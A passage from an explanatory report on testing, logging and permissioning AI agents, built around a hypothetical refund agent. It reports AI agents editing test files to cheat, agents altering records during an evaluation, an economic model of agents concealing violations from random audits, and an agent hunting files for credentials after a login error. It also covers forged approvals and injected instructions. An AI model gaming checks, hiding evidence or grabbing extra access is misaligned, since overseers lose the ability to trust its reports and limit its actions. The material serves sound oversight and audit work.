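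### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds in 96% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.96^8, or about 72%. A customer with eight claims in a year would have more than a one-in-four chance that at least one would go wrong.

That calculation treats every case as equally difficult. At the other extreme, the agent might always succeed on 96% of cases and always fail on the remaining 4%. It would then handle 96% of cases correctly all eight times. Both agents would score 96% on single attempts, so to tell them apart, the auditor has to repeat each case several times and check whether the same cases keep failing. The difference affects repairs, because engineers can study a case that always fails but may have trouble reproducing a fault that appears once in 25 runs.

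*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) measured the gap between occasional and consistent success. It introduced a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, about a fifth of them public. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated attempts and across a whole family, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so the lower scores reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

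These figures can't be used directly as a failure rate for the refund agent, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during development, and they tested single answers, without tools. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than with text. If the refund agent accepts photographs of broken kettles as evidence, the shop should test those cases separately and repeat them more often.

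### Has the new version become worse?

When the shop changes the agent's instructions or model, it also wants to know whether the change caused a regression. Suppose the old version resolves 95% of claims correctly, and the shop wants to detect a drop to 90% in the new version. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the drop, which statisticians call 80% power.

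The number of runs per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the drop the shop wants to detect. With 430 runs of each version, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about 1.8 percentage points. The shop raises an alarm only when the measured drop exceeds 1.96 times that amount, or about 3.5 points. If the true drop is 5 points, the measured drop will exceed this threshold about 80% of the time.

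A team that runs each version only 50 times would need to see a drop of about 10 points before raising an alarm, and would miss a true 5-point drop more than four times in five. Detecting a smaller drop takes far more runs, about 8,200 per version for a fall from 95% to 94%. A tester who only wants to detect declines, not improvements, can use a one-sided test, which reduces the runs needed to detect a 5-point drop from about 430 per version to about 340.

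In ordinary regression testing, one run is enough to show that a deterministic program gives a different answer after a change. A team that requires 860 runs to check every small edit to the agent's instructions will probably stop checking, so the number of runs required also matters for safety.

### Stopping a test early

Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 test cases would cost $25,000 to $75,000. One way to save money is sequential testing, in which the tester checks the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard method in the 1940s.

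Suppose the shop is satisfied with a 90% success rate and wants to catch an agent that succeeds only 80% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the good agent and a 10% chance of accepting the bad one. The tester starts with a score of 1. A failure is twice as likely from the bad agent (20% against 10%), so each failure doubles the score. A success is slightly less likely from the bad agent (80% against 90%), so each success multiplies the score by 8/9. The permitted error rates set the limits. The tester rejects the agent if the score reaches 18 (0.90/0.05) and accepts it if the score falls to 0.105 (0.10/0.95).

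Twenty successes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and five failures in a row are enough to reject it. Mixed results take longer. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs if the true success rate is either 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. If the true rate lies in between, the average rises to around 80. Testers can't safely shorten a fixed-length test by stopping as soon as the result looks good, because each extra look is another chance to be misled by luck.

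AgentAssay, open-source software released in March 2026, applies this method to agents. It returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. If the shop requires 85% success and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the plausible range for its true rate is roughly 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%, and the agent just passes. An inconclusive result goes to a person, who can order more runs or accept the risk. The software also corrects for the number of test cases. Without a correction, 20 independent cases, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

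Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs and cost 227 dollars. They covered five models and three kinds of work: online shopping, customer support and writing code. In the cost comparison, sequential testing took 22 runs to produce a verdict, instead of a fixed 100.

That saving is probably close to the best case. The agents passed every test, so a sequential test would have stopped as early as possible. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs. The tasks were also small, averaging about 0.3 cents per run, so the experiments provide little evidence about long and expensive runs.

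Bhardwaj also tested a method that gets more information from each run. The software reduces a trace to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how much the run cost. It then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. The paper reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time (79% elsewhere in the text), while pass/fail tests detected none. But the pass rate never fell, so the pass/fail tests had nothing to detect. Bhardwaj had not yet made an agent worse on purpose to see whether the software would detect the change, so it is unclear how many of the detected changes would matter to a deployer. A fingerprint alarm is therefore a reason to read some traces, but weak grounds for blocking a release.

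The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. For example, if the shop adds a rule that the agent must look up the delivery date before every refund, it can search last month's traces for violations without running the agent again. But a new version of the agent has no traces until somebody runs it, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. For a regression test, the shop can at most save half the runs by reusing the old version's traces, provided the test conditions have not changed.

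### Testing without knowing the right answer

All these calculations assume that someone can decide whether a run succeeded. Writing out the right answer for each of thousands of varied conversations would take far too long. Huo and colleagues recommend two older software-testing techniques that reduce this work.

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold in every run, and a program generates the cases. For the refund agent, the rule could be that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. The program generates orders with discounts, several items and earlier partial refunds, along with customers who ask twice or change their story. After each run, it adds up the refunds and compares the total with the amount paid. The tester doesn't have to decide in advance what the agent should do for each customer. The tester can also send generated refund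 requests directly to the harness, without the model, and check hundreds of thousands of combinations at little expense.

Metamorphic testing compares two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. A tester might take a claim about a cracked kettle and change only the customer's name, which should not affect the decision or the amount. If the agent refunds Anna and refuses Mehmet, something is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know whether the claim deserved a refund.

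If an agent approves a borderline claim 95% of the time, two independent runs of exactly the same message will produce different decisions in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. One difference between the decisions for Anna and Mehmet is therefore weak evidence that the name mattered. The tester has to run many pairs and check whether decisions differ more often when the name changes than when nothing does. An ordinary program should always give the same answer to identical claims, so a software tester can usually treat the first such difference as a bug.

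Both techniques can miss mistakes. An agent that refuses every claim would satisfy the rule about total refunds and treat Anna and Mehmet alike, so the shop still needs some test cases with known answers.

### Failures too rare to test for

Software engineers met the limits of this kind of testing long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that just met it would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

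Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could not count on avoiding this problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But showing that the failures are independent would, they argued, take the impossible amount of testing that voting was meant to avoid. They cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

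The same objection applies to using one AI model to check another. Suppose a second model reviews the refund agent's decisions, and each model accepts one forged approval in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in 10,000. But they read the same forged email and may have learned from much of the same text, so both could accept as many as one in 100. The shop has to test the two models together, and it needs almost 30,000 runs without a failure to show that they both accept fewer than one forged approval in 10,000.

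Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. The refund agent partly fits this exception because the shop can run many copies at once and can tolerate most kinds of mistake at rates far above one in a billion. For wrongly refused claims or small overpayments, the shop can learn something useful from a few hundred or a few thousand runs.

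Testing quickly becomes impractical for the worst outcomes. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day and wants to expect no more than one disclosure of another customer's address in ten years. Demonstrating that rate, one in 36.5 million conversations, would take about 109 million runs without a disclosure. Even at one cent per run, the test would cost more than a million euros, and the shop would have to repeat it for a new model. It would do better to change the order tool to return only the logged-in customer's orders, so that the model never receives another customer's address and can't disclose it. Engineers can review and test those few lines of code in the ordinary way.

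## What must be recorded so that an agent's actions can be reconstructed?

Engineers can often find out why an ordinary program did something by running it again with the same input. An agent may act differently the second time, so a rerun shows only what it might have done. If the operator did not record what happened at the time, an auditor may never find out.

An auditor examining a refund wants to know which agent acted, for whom, under what authority, with which model and instructions, on what information, and with what result. The record needs one or more fields to answer each question. Suppose the hypothetical refund agent repays 180 euros for a coffee machine that arrived broken. The record of that tool call could look like this, where a "hash" is a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if the text does.

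| Question | Contents of the record |
|---|---|
| Which action? | Run 88213, step 3, 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 |
| Which agent? | Refund agent, harness release 5.2, using its own account at the payment system |
| For whom? | Logged-in customer C-4471, who placed order 70916 |
| Under what authority? | Refund policy version 7: up to 200 euros per order without an employee's approval |
| Which model and instructions? | Exact model version; hashes of the standing instructions and tool descriptions |
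| On what information? | Hash and location of the customer's message; result of the order lookup in step 2 (180 euros paid, delivered 28 October) |
| What did the agent request? | Refund of 180.00 euros on order 70916 to the original payment method |
| What did the harness decide? | Allowed: the order belongs to the customer, no earlier refunds, daily cap not reached |
| With what result? | Payment system confirmed refund P-55820 at 14:02:13 |
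| Has anyone changed the record? | Hash of the previous record and hash of this one |

The hash of the instructions is useful only if the shop also keeps every version of the text. An auditor can then hash each version to find the one that was live on 3 November. The record must also include the lookup result as the model received it, because the order database may have changed since.

Even a full list of tool calls can leave out the cause of a mistake. Harnesses often shorten long conversations by replacing older messages with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark on which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. If a customer wrote "my old card is closed, please don't refund to it" and the summary dropped that sentence, the tool calls would show a refund to the old card but not why the agent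 sent it there. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to record each summary's input and output. They also cite a study of existing agent logs, which rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps.

A log can record an approval without showing that the action was properly authorised. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission from a separate authorisation server, covering that recipient and that attachment. The server's complete log contains no such permission. The click shows only that something happened in the chat window under that user's account, which doesn't satisfy the policy. Neither record could show what the user understood.

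When one agent hands work to another, the record must show the whole chain of delegation. Suppose a general shopping assistant passes the coffee-machine claim to the refund agent. A record that identifies only the refund agent would not show whether the assistant had the right to ask for a refund. Each agent may also keep its own log, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no single log then contains the full reasoning behind a decision. If all the agents record the same run number, an auditor can combine their logs.

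### A debugging log and an audit trail

Most software teams keep logs mainly to help engineers fix faults. An engineer who suspects a fault in the order lookup might add a line that prints "lookup ok" and delete it a week later. An audit trail has to let someone else reconstruct what happened and under whose authority, possibly years later and during a dispute.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design for producing such a trail. One component, the "reasoning plane", decides whether each action may go ahead. Four others enforce the decision in the network, the identity system, the computer the agent runs on, and the data stores. The reasoning plane creates one record for each decision, and the other four add signed notes on whether they enforced it.

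This kind of audit trail differs from a debugging log in three main ways. Every audit record has the same fields, so an auditor can search for all refunds under policy version 7 without guessing how a programmer worded each line. Every decision produces a record, whether or not an engineer added a logging statement. The component that writes the record is also outside the agent's control. If the model wrote its own log through a tool, an injected instruction could make it leave something out.

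Tallam also wants an auditor to be able to work with an incomplete trail. The record of the 180-euro refund refers to the lookup in step 2. If the lookup's record is missing, the auditor can still tell from that reference that something happened there and that its details are lost. In tests on 1,000 synthetic workflows, Tallam's software never ruled out an action that had taken place, however many records were missing. Nobody has yet tested the full design with a live agent.

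Even if a system is designed so that "every decision produces a record", a crash between the payment and the logging step could leave the payment unrecorded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that the infrastructure store the record before carrying out the action. Databases have long used a similar method to protect against crashes. The payment may still fail after the shop has stored the record, so the harness has to add a second record with the result. The method also covers only actions that go through that infrastructure, so a refund can go unrecorded if the agent can reach the payment system by another route.

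### Hash chaining

Once a record exists, the shop needs to be able to show that nobody has changed it. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*h*_i = *H*(*h*_(i−1), *r*_i)

Here *r*_i is the new record, *h*_(i−1) is the previous hash and *H* is the hash function. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find a different text with the same hash. A toy function simple enough to compute by hand multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund amount, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from 1.

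| Record | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 euros | 31 × 1 + 64 = 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 180 euros | 31 × 95 + 180 = 3,125; remainder 134 | 134 |
| 3 | 25 euros | 31 × 134 + 25 = 4,179; remainder 191 | 191 |

If someone later changes the second refund from 180 to 80 euros, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 34 for that record instead of the stored 134 and knows that something is wrong. If someone deletes the second record, the last hash comes out as 976 instead of 191.

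A forger who can edit the whole log can also recalculate the hashes. With the refund changed to 80 euros, the chain becomes 95, 34, 82, and every step is correct. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original last hash, 191, that the forger could not change. The auditor needs the same copy to notice that someone has cut off the end of the log, because 95, 134 is also a valid chain. The shop could send its latest hash to the auditor every hour. A forger could then rewrite only the records added since the last copy without being detected.

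If the agent made a fourth refund, of 200 euros, that nobody recorded, the chain would still be 95, 134, 191. The auditor's copy of the last hash would still match, because the hash chain protects only the records entered in it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness keep false records. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

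### Finding actions that nobody recorded

Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent made three proper refunds. In the other, it also made a fourth, improper refund and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell them apart and can't safely conclude in either case that every refund followed the policy.

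The auditor therefore needs a second record that the agent and its operators don't write. For refunds, the shop already has one in the payment system. The auditor compares the two records. A payment with no matching entry in the agent's log points to an incomplete log, and a log entry with no matching payment points to a refund that failed or never happened. Financial auditors make the same comparison when they check a company's books against its bank statements.

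The comparison works only if the auditor can tell which payments the agent made. In Zhao's example, the mail system shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three, but a person may have used the same account, so the auditor can't determine who sent the fourth. Giving the refund agent its own account at the payment system avoids this problem.

Disproving a claim of perfect compliance takes much less evidence than supporting it. One confirmed refund that broke the policy disproves the claim that all refunds complied, but supporting that claim requires evidence that the auditor has seen every refund.

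Some actions leave no trace in any outside system. If the agent only reads another customer's order, no payment or email results, so the order database has to log the read. Coding agents' actions are even harder to reconstruct, because these agents may run hundreds of commands on a machine that keeps no separate record of them. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the saved records showed a gap.

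Careful reading doesn't reliably distinguish altered records from clean ones. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. The human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

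A second record, kept where the harness could not write to it, worked much better. It contained all traffic between harness and model, every process started and every file changed. Simple programs compared it with the harness's own record. Using comparison rules fixed beforehand, the programs found 64 of 66 alterations across 84 runs and raised no false alarms about invented or changed text. When a harness showed the model a false test result and saved the same result in its own record, the log of model traffic contained the false result too, but the log of processes showed that it was false in all 11 cases.

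These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to longer or different work. An attacker could also get a fabrication past the original rules by reusing a genuine sentence from the same record. All 35 fabrications of this kind got through, but a one-line fix stopped such attempts in the next round.

### Current formats

A company can base its records on the conventions for AI agents from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to collect data about running software. The conventions give standard names to facts such as the agent's identity, the model and the tool it called, and they link each operation to the one that started it. In 2025, the project still labelled them as in development. They are meant mainly to help engineers monitor and debug systems, and recording message text and tool call details is optional. A company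 that wants an audit trail would have to turn on both and add its own fields for authority and policy.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, does address authority in its September 2026 draft on an "AI Identity Management System". The draft describes how an agent can prove who it is and what it may do. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and lists seven minimum fields. Zhao notes that these include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A record could therefore meet the minimum and show that the agent asked for a refund without showing the amount or the account. The draft may change, and it creates no legal duty. The international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was also still a final draft in September 2026.

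Ready-made software is also appearing. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source, hash-chained audit trail that an agent's vendor runs and its customer can verify. This would help a shop that buys its agent and doesn't want to rely on the vendor's word. The shop would still have to compare the trail with its own payment records, since a vendor can leave an event out of it from the start.

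### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can explain what the tool calls don't. Suppose two traces contain the same lookup and the same 180-euro refund. In one, the model wrote that the machine arrived broken six days ago, within the return period. In the other, it wrote that the customer had forwarded a manager's approval. Both refunds may be correct, but the second trace shows that the agent gives weight to forwarded approvals, which a forger could exploit.

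The reasoning can also be incomplete or misleading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes it as well established that the plan in a model's reasoning can differ from the strategy the model follows. It adds that models can't solve some hard tasks without writing out certain steps, so the reasoning is more informative for those tasks. A refund decision is probably simple enough for a model to make without writing down the real reason. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. Several developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the shop should record whether it received the full text or a summary.

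An agent's own account of its work is a separate kind of evidence, and its usefulness depends heavily on the model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined models that cheated on coding tasks, for instance by editing a test file against instructions. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 84% of the cases where it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. An auditor who relied on these accounts would have caught most of Kimi K3's cheating and none of Gemini 3.6 Flash's.

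Auditors can easily give an agent's stated reasoning too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three AI readers to quote the evidence for their conclusions about a run. The readers overestimated how much of that evidence rested on anything besides the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. It is safer to use the reasoning as a lead. If the model wrote that it had checked the delivery date, the auditor looks for a record of the lookup and reads the date it returned.

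### Can more auditing lead to more concealment?

An agent that anticipates an audit might try to alter the records, as some agents did during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this problem with an economic model.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal it, and concealment lowers its payoff. The provider commits to auditing at random with a given probability and sets the penalty for a violation that an audit detects. The agent knows these rules and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Economists have long used similar models for crime, where a severe fine can make up for rare inspections. A person's wealth limits the fine, but the provider of an AI agent writes the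 agent's training objective, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes.

In an invented example, a single agent has one way to conceal a violation. The authorised action scores 0. A violation gains the agent 10 points, but the penalty is 100 points if an audit detects it. An audit always detects an unconcealed violation. Concealing the violation loses the agent 4 points and reduces the chance of detection to 20%.

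| Chance of an audit | Open violation | Concealed violation | Agent's choice | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 0.8 = 5.2 | Violate openly | 4% |
| 10% | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 | Violate and conceal | 2% |
| 35% | 10 − 35 = −25 | 10 − 4 − 7 = −1 | Behave | – |

When the chance of an audit rises from 4% to 10%, the agent starts to hide its violations, and the chance of catching it falls by half. A provider that counted only detected violations might think the extra audits had worked.

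To deter the agent, the provider has to make every version of the violation unattractive. The chance of an audit must exceed the largest value of

(gain − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit detects the violation × penalty)

For the open violation this is 10 / (1 × 100), or 10%. For the concealed one it is 6 / (0.2 × 100), or 30%, so the provider has to audit more than 30% of runs. If the penalty were 1,000 points, auditing just over 3% would be enough.

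If the agent can erase all the evidence for 4 points, the chance of detection is zero, and the agent gains 6 points however often the provider audits and however large the penalty is. This is Gans and Holden's main result. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't find out in advance which runs the provider will audit, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from a violation, the provider has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce that gain, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task has no permitted solution.

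The model assumes that agents weigh penalties in this way, but real agents may not. Gans and Holden themselves say that a stated penalty does not necessarily change what an agent prefers. In the coding experiments of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a threat of review deterred only one of the AI models registered for the test, while one sentence stating the rule stopped cheating in all of them. A shop should therefore state its rules clearly before it relies on deterrence.

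The shop also doesn't train the model, so it can't set the penalty. But it can store its records where the agent has no access, choose at random which finished runs to audit, and count a case as handled properly when the agent passes it to an employee instead of forcing a solution. These precautions take little effort and are useful even if the agent never tries to hide anything.

### Volume, personal data, secrets and retention

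Storage is usually the smallest cost. If each conversation produces 100 kilobytes of records, 10,000 conversations a day produce 365 gigabytes a year. A second, independent record adds to this. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the second record needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form they stored.

Reading the records costs far more. At five minutes per conversation, one day's traffic would take an employee 833 hours. The evaluation group METR used AI to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts and a large message board after the July incident, and *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $400,000 in API credits. The shop can keep a compact record of every refund, use software to compare all of them with the payment system, and have people read a random sample and the cases that don't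 match. It shouldn't save money by recording only a sample of refunds, as engineers often do with debugging logs, because nobody could then tell whether a missing refund had been left out by sampling or concealed.

Customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes photographs of their homes. Most checks don't need these details, so the compact record can contain an order number and a hash, with the full text in an encrypted store that few people can open. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers. Computing a keyed hash requires a secret key, whereas someone who obtained a log of ordinary hashes could hash a list of known email addresses and look for matches.

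Logs can also contain passwords and access keys, for example when a harness saves a complete request to the payment system. The harness can keep the key out of the log by adding it to the request after writing the record. Customers may still type card numbers into the chat, so the software should also search for text that looks like a card number and remove it before calculating the hash. The shop can test this by sending a fake card number through the agent and searching every log for it.

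Deleting old records conflicts with hash chaining, because a missing record breaks the chain. One solution is to hash each customer's message together with a random number, put only the hash in the chain, and store the message and the number elsewhere. If the shop later deletes both, the chain can still be checked, and nobody can confirm a guess at what the message said. Tallam instead accepts that nobody can check the part of the chain before a certain date.

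The law sets minimum periods for some records, but the shop also has to consider when its auditor comes. If it deletes conversations after 90 days and has an audit once a year, the auditor can't examine conversations from the first nine months. The auditor could draw a random sample every month and have the shop keep those conversations until the audit. The shop also has to make an exception to its deletion schedule if the agent has a long-term memory. If the refund agent saved the note "this customer always gets refunds without photos" eight months ago, the shop has to keep the conversation that produced it for as long as the agent can still read the note.

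## How are an agent's permissions set and reviewed?

The refund agent has its own account at the payment system, which lets an auditor identify its payments and also determines which payments it can make, regardless of the model's instructions. Organisations have long managed accounts and access rights for employees and ordinary programs, and much of that experience applies to agents. NIST wrote in a 2026 post that many of the weak practices now appearing around agents have troubled identity systems for decades.

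### Whose authority does the agent use?

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that requester may do what it asks. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, stress that one doesn't imply the other. A payment system may confirm that a request came from the refund agent and still be right to refuse it. Delegation means one party passes some of its authority to another, as when a customer asks the agent to act on an order.

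Suppose the shop gives the agent the login of Maria, who runs customer service. Maria can refund 2,000 euros, edit bank details and export the customer list, so the agent can too. If a fault in the harness lets a 2,000-euro refund request through, the payment system will pay it. If the payment log shows that "Maria" refunded 180 euros at 14:02, nobody can tell from it whether she or the agent did it. And if the shop suspects the agent, it can't cut off the agent's access without locking Maria out.

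The remedy is to give each agent a separate identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of approved agents, which staff regularly compare with the agents running. It also recommends that systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register.

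The agencies also favour short-lived credentials. A credential is whatever a program presents to gain access, such as a password, a key or a token. If a thief copies a key that works for a year on every order, the shop may lose money until somebody notices. A token that works for 15 minutes, on one order, and only for a refund to the original payment method is almost useless to a thief. The harness should request these tokens and keep them away from the model. If the model could obtain new tokens at any time, the short lifespan would offer little protection.

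Each token should carry only the authority the task needs. For the broken coffee machine, the customer may ask about any of their own orders and the shop's limit is 200 euros, but the task concerns a single order of 180 euros. The token should permit at most 180 euros on that order. If the agent passes the task to another agent, the second agent should receive the same authority or less.

Surapani and colleagues want software to check an agent's authority at every tool call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent. The system keeps relying on its earlier approval while the attacker reaches account data, then billing and refunds.

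Working out which permissions a task needs is harder for an agent than for a web form, because nobody fixes the agent's steps in advance. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". By November 2026, NIST had not published a practice guide and was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence").

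### A permission table for the refund agent

For a narrow agent, the shop can set permissions fairly well by listing each kind of action and deciding whether to allow it, forbid it or require approval first.

| Action | Allowed | Behind an approval gate | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The logged-in customer's orders | Orders the customer says they placed without logging in | Other customers' orders; full card numbers |
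| Write | The reason for a refund, on the order it concerns | Correction of a misspelt name | Bank details, prices, the agent's own permissions |
| Pay | Refunds of up to 200 euros per order, to the original payment method | Larger refunds; guarantee claims after the return period | Payments to any other account |
| Send | Emails to the address on the customer's account | Emails with attachments | Emails to anyone else |
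| Delete | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

For guarantee claims, the harness holds the payment until an employee decides whether to approve it. This lets the shop block late refunds without rejecting the valid claim for the kettle that failed after eleven months.

Software can enforce most of this table exactly. For example, it can check that an email's recipient matches the address on the account. But it can't reliably tell whether the email promises the customer something the shop never offered, so the permission to send still depends partly on the model's judgement.

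### When harmless permissions combine

Some customers close the card they paid with, so the shop might want to add a tool that lets the agent update the bank account for refunds, which moves no money by itself. The shop might also let the agent pay refunds to the account on record, which seems safe because that account belongs to the customer. But if the agent has both permissions, someone who finds a customer's chat session open on a shared computer can have the agent enter a new account and then send 180 euros to it, and each tool call would pass its own check.

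To prevent this, the harness has to check the calls together. It could require an employee's approval for any refund within seven days of a change to the bank account. But someone has to identify the dangerous combination first, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Six permissions form 15 pairs, and a seventh adds six more, not counting sequences of three or four actions. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name enforcement while the agent is running and limits on combined access as the two main gaps in current designs.

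A second agent can extend the first one's reach in much the same way. Suppose the shop also has a warehouse agent that can send replacement goods. The refund agent can't ship anything, but it can message the warehouse agent. A fraudster who persuades the refund agent to request a replacement for a 900-euro coffee machine gets around the 200-euro limit. Security specialists call the warehouse agent a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

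The warehouse agent's tools should therefore check whether this customer is entitled to a replacement on this order, instead of approving the request because it came from a trusted colleague. Anthropic found a related problem in its coding agent, Claude Code, which can hand parts of a task to other agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second agent receives the first one's instruction as if a user had written it, so a task the user never requested looks authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks a task before the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back.

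### A permission review

Permissions tend to accumulate because engineers add them for trials or to get around error messages, and no one is responsible for removing them later. A permission review compares what each agent can do with what it needs to do.

The reviewer starts by listing every agent, including forgotten experiments, and naming the employee responsible for each. The accounts and keys in the payment system, database and mail system are a better starting point than a list from the engineering team, because they include agents that nobody registered. An agent without an owner should lose its access until someone takes responsibility for it.

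The reviewer then compares granted access with used access. The permissions that matter here are those of the account behind each tool. The order tool may show the model only one customer's orders while the database account behind it can read all of them. An invented review of the refund agent's accounts could produce these results:

| Permission of the agent's accounts | Uses in 90 days | Decision |
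|---|---|---|
| Read the logged-in customer's orders | 41,200 | Keep |
| Refund up to 200 euros per order | 6,300 | Keep |
| Read every customer's orders | 0 | Remove |
| Issue gift vouchers | 0 | Remove |
| Export orders to a file | 2 | Suspend and find out what happened |

The two exports may deserve the most attention, since none of the agent's tools should need them. A count of zero does not prove that a permission is unnecessary. If the shop needs a permission once a year on average, there is a 78% chance that it will go unused for 90 days. The owner should therefore have a chance to explain an unused permission, and the shop should be able to restore it quickly. An agent can ask an employee for a rarely used permission when it needs one.

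Next, the reviewer repeats the pre-deployment check that software enforces the limits. The reviewer sends forbidden requests with the agent's credentials but without using its model. The requests involve dummy customers and orders, so one that wrongly succeeds does no damage. If only the model's instructions prevent a forbidden action, the reviewer should record the permission as granted.

Finally, the reviewer sets a date for the next review, perhaps in three months, and lists events that would bring it forward, such as a new tool, a connection to another agent or the owner's departure.

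Many companies already do something similar for staff, with a manager periodically reviewing a list of what each employee can access and confirming or removing each item. The same procedure can be used for agents, but without two safeguards that exist for employees. First, the personnel department knows when an employee leaves or changes jobs, whereas an abandoned agent may keep its credentials indefinitely. Second, most employees ignore access they don't need, but Anthropic's internal records include an agent that met a login error and began searching through files for other credentials. An unused credential is therefore a greater risk within an agent's reach than within an employee's.

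Separation of duties is another old control. In many accounts departments, the person who enters a supplier's bank details may not approve payments to that supplier, so a fraud needs two people. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the shop, one agent could read the customer's message and the order, then fill in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason code. A second agent, which never sees anything the customer wrote, could check the form against the shop's records and pay. An instruction hidden in a gift message would then reach only the first agent, which can't pay.

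The agencies also propose that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and that a person also approve the most serious actions. But agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reliable than agreement among employees.

### Two deleted databases

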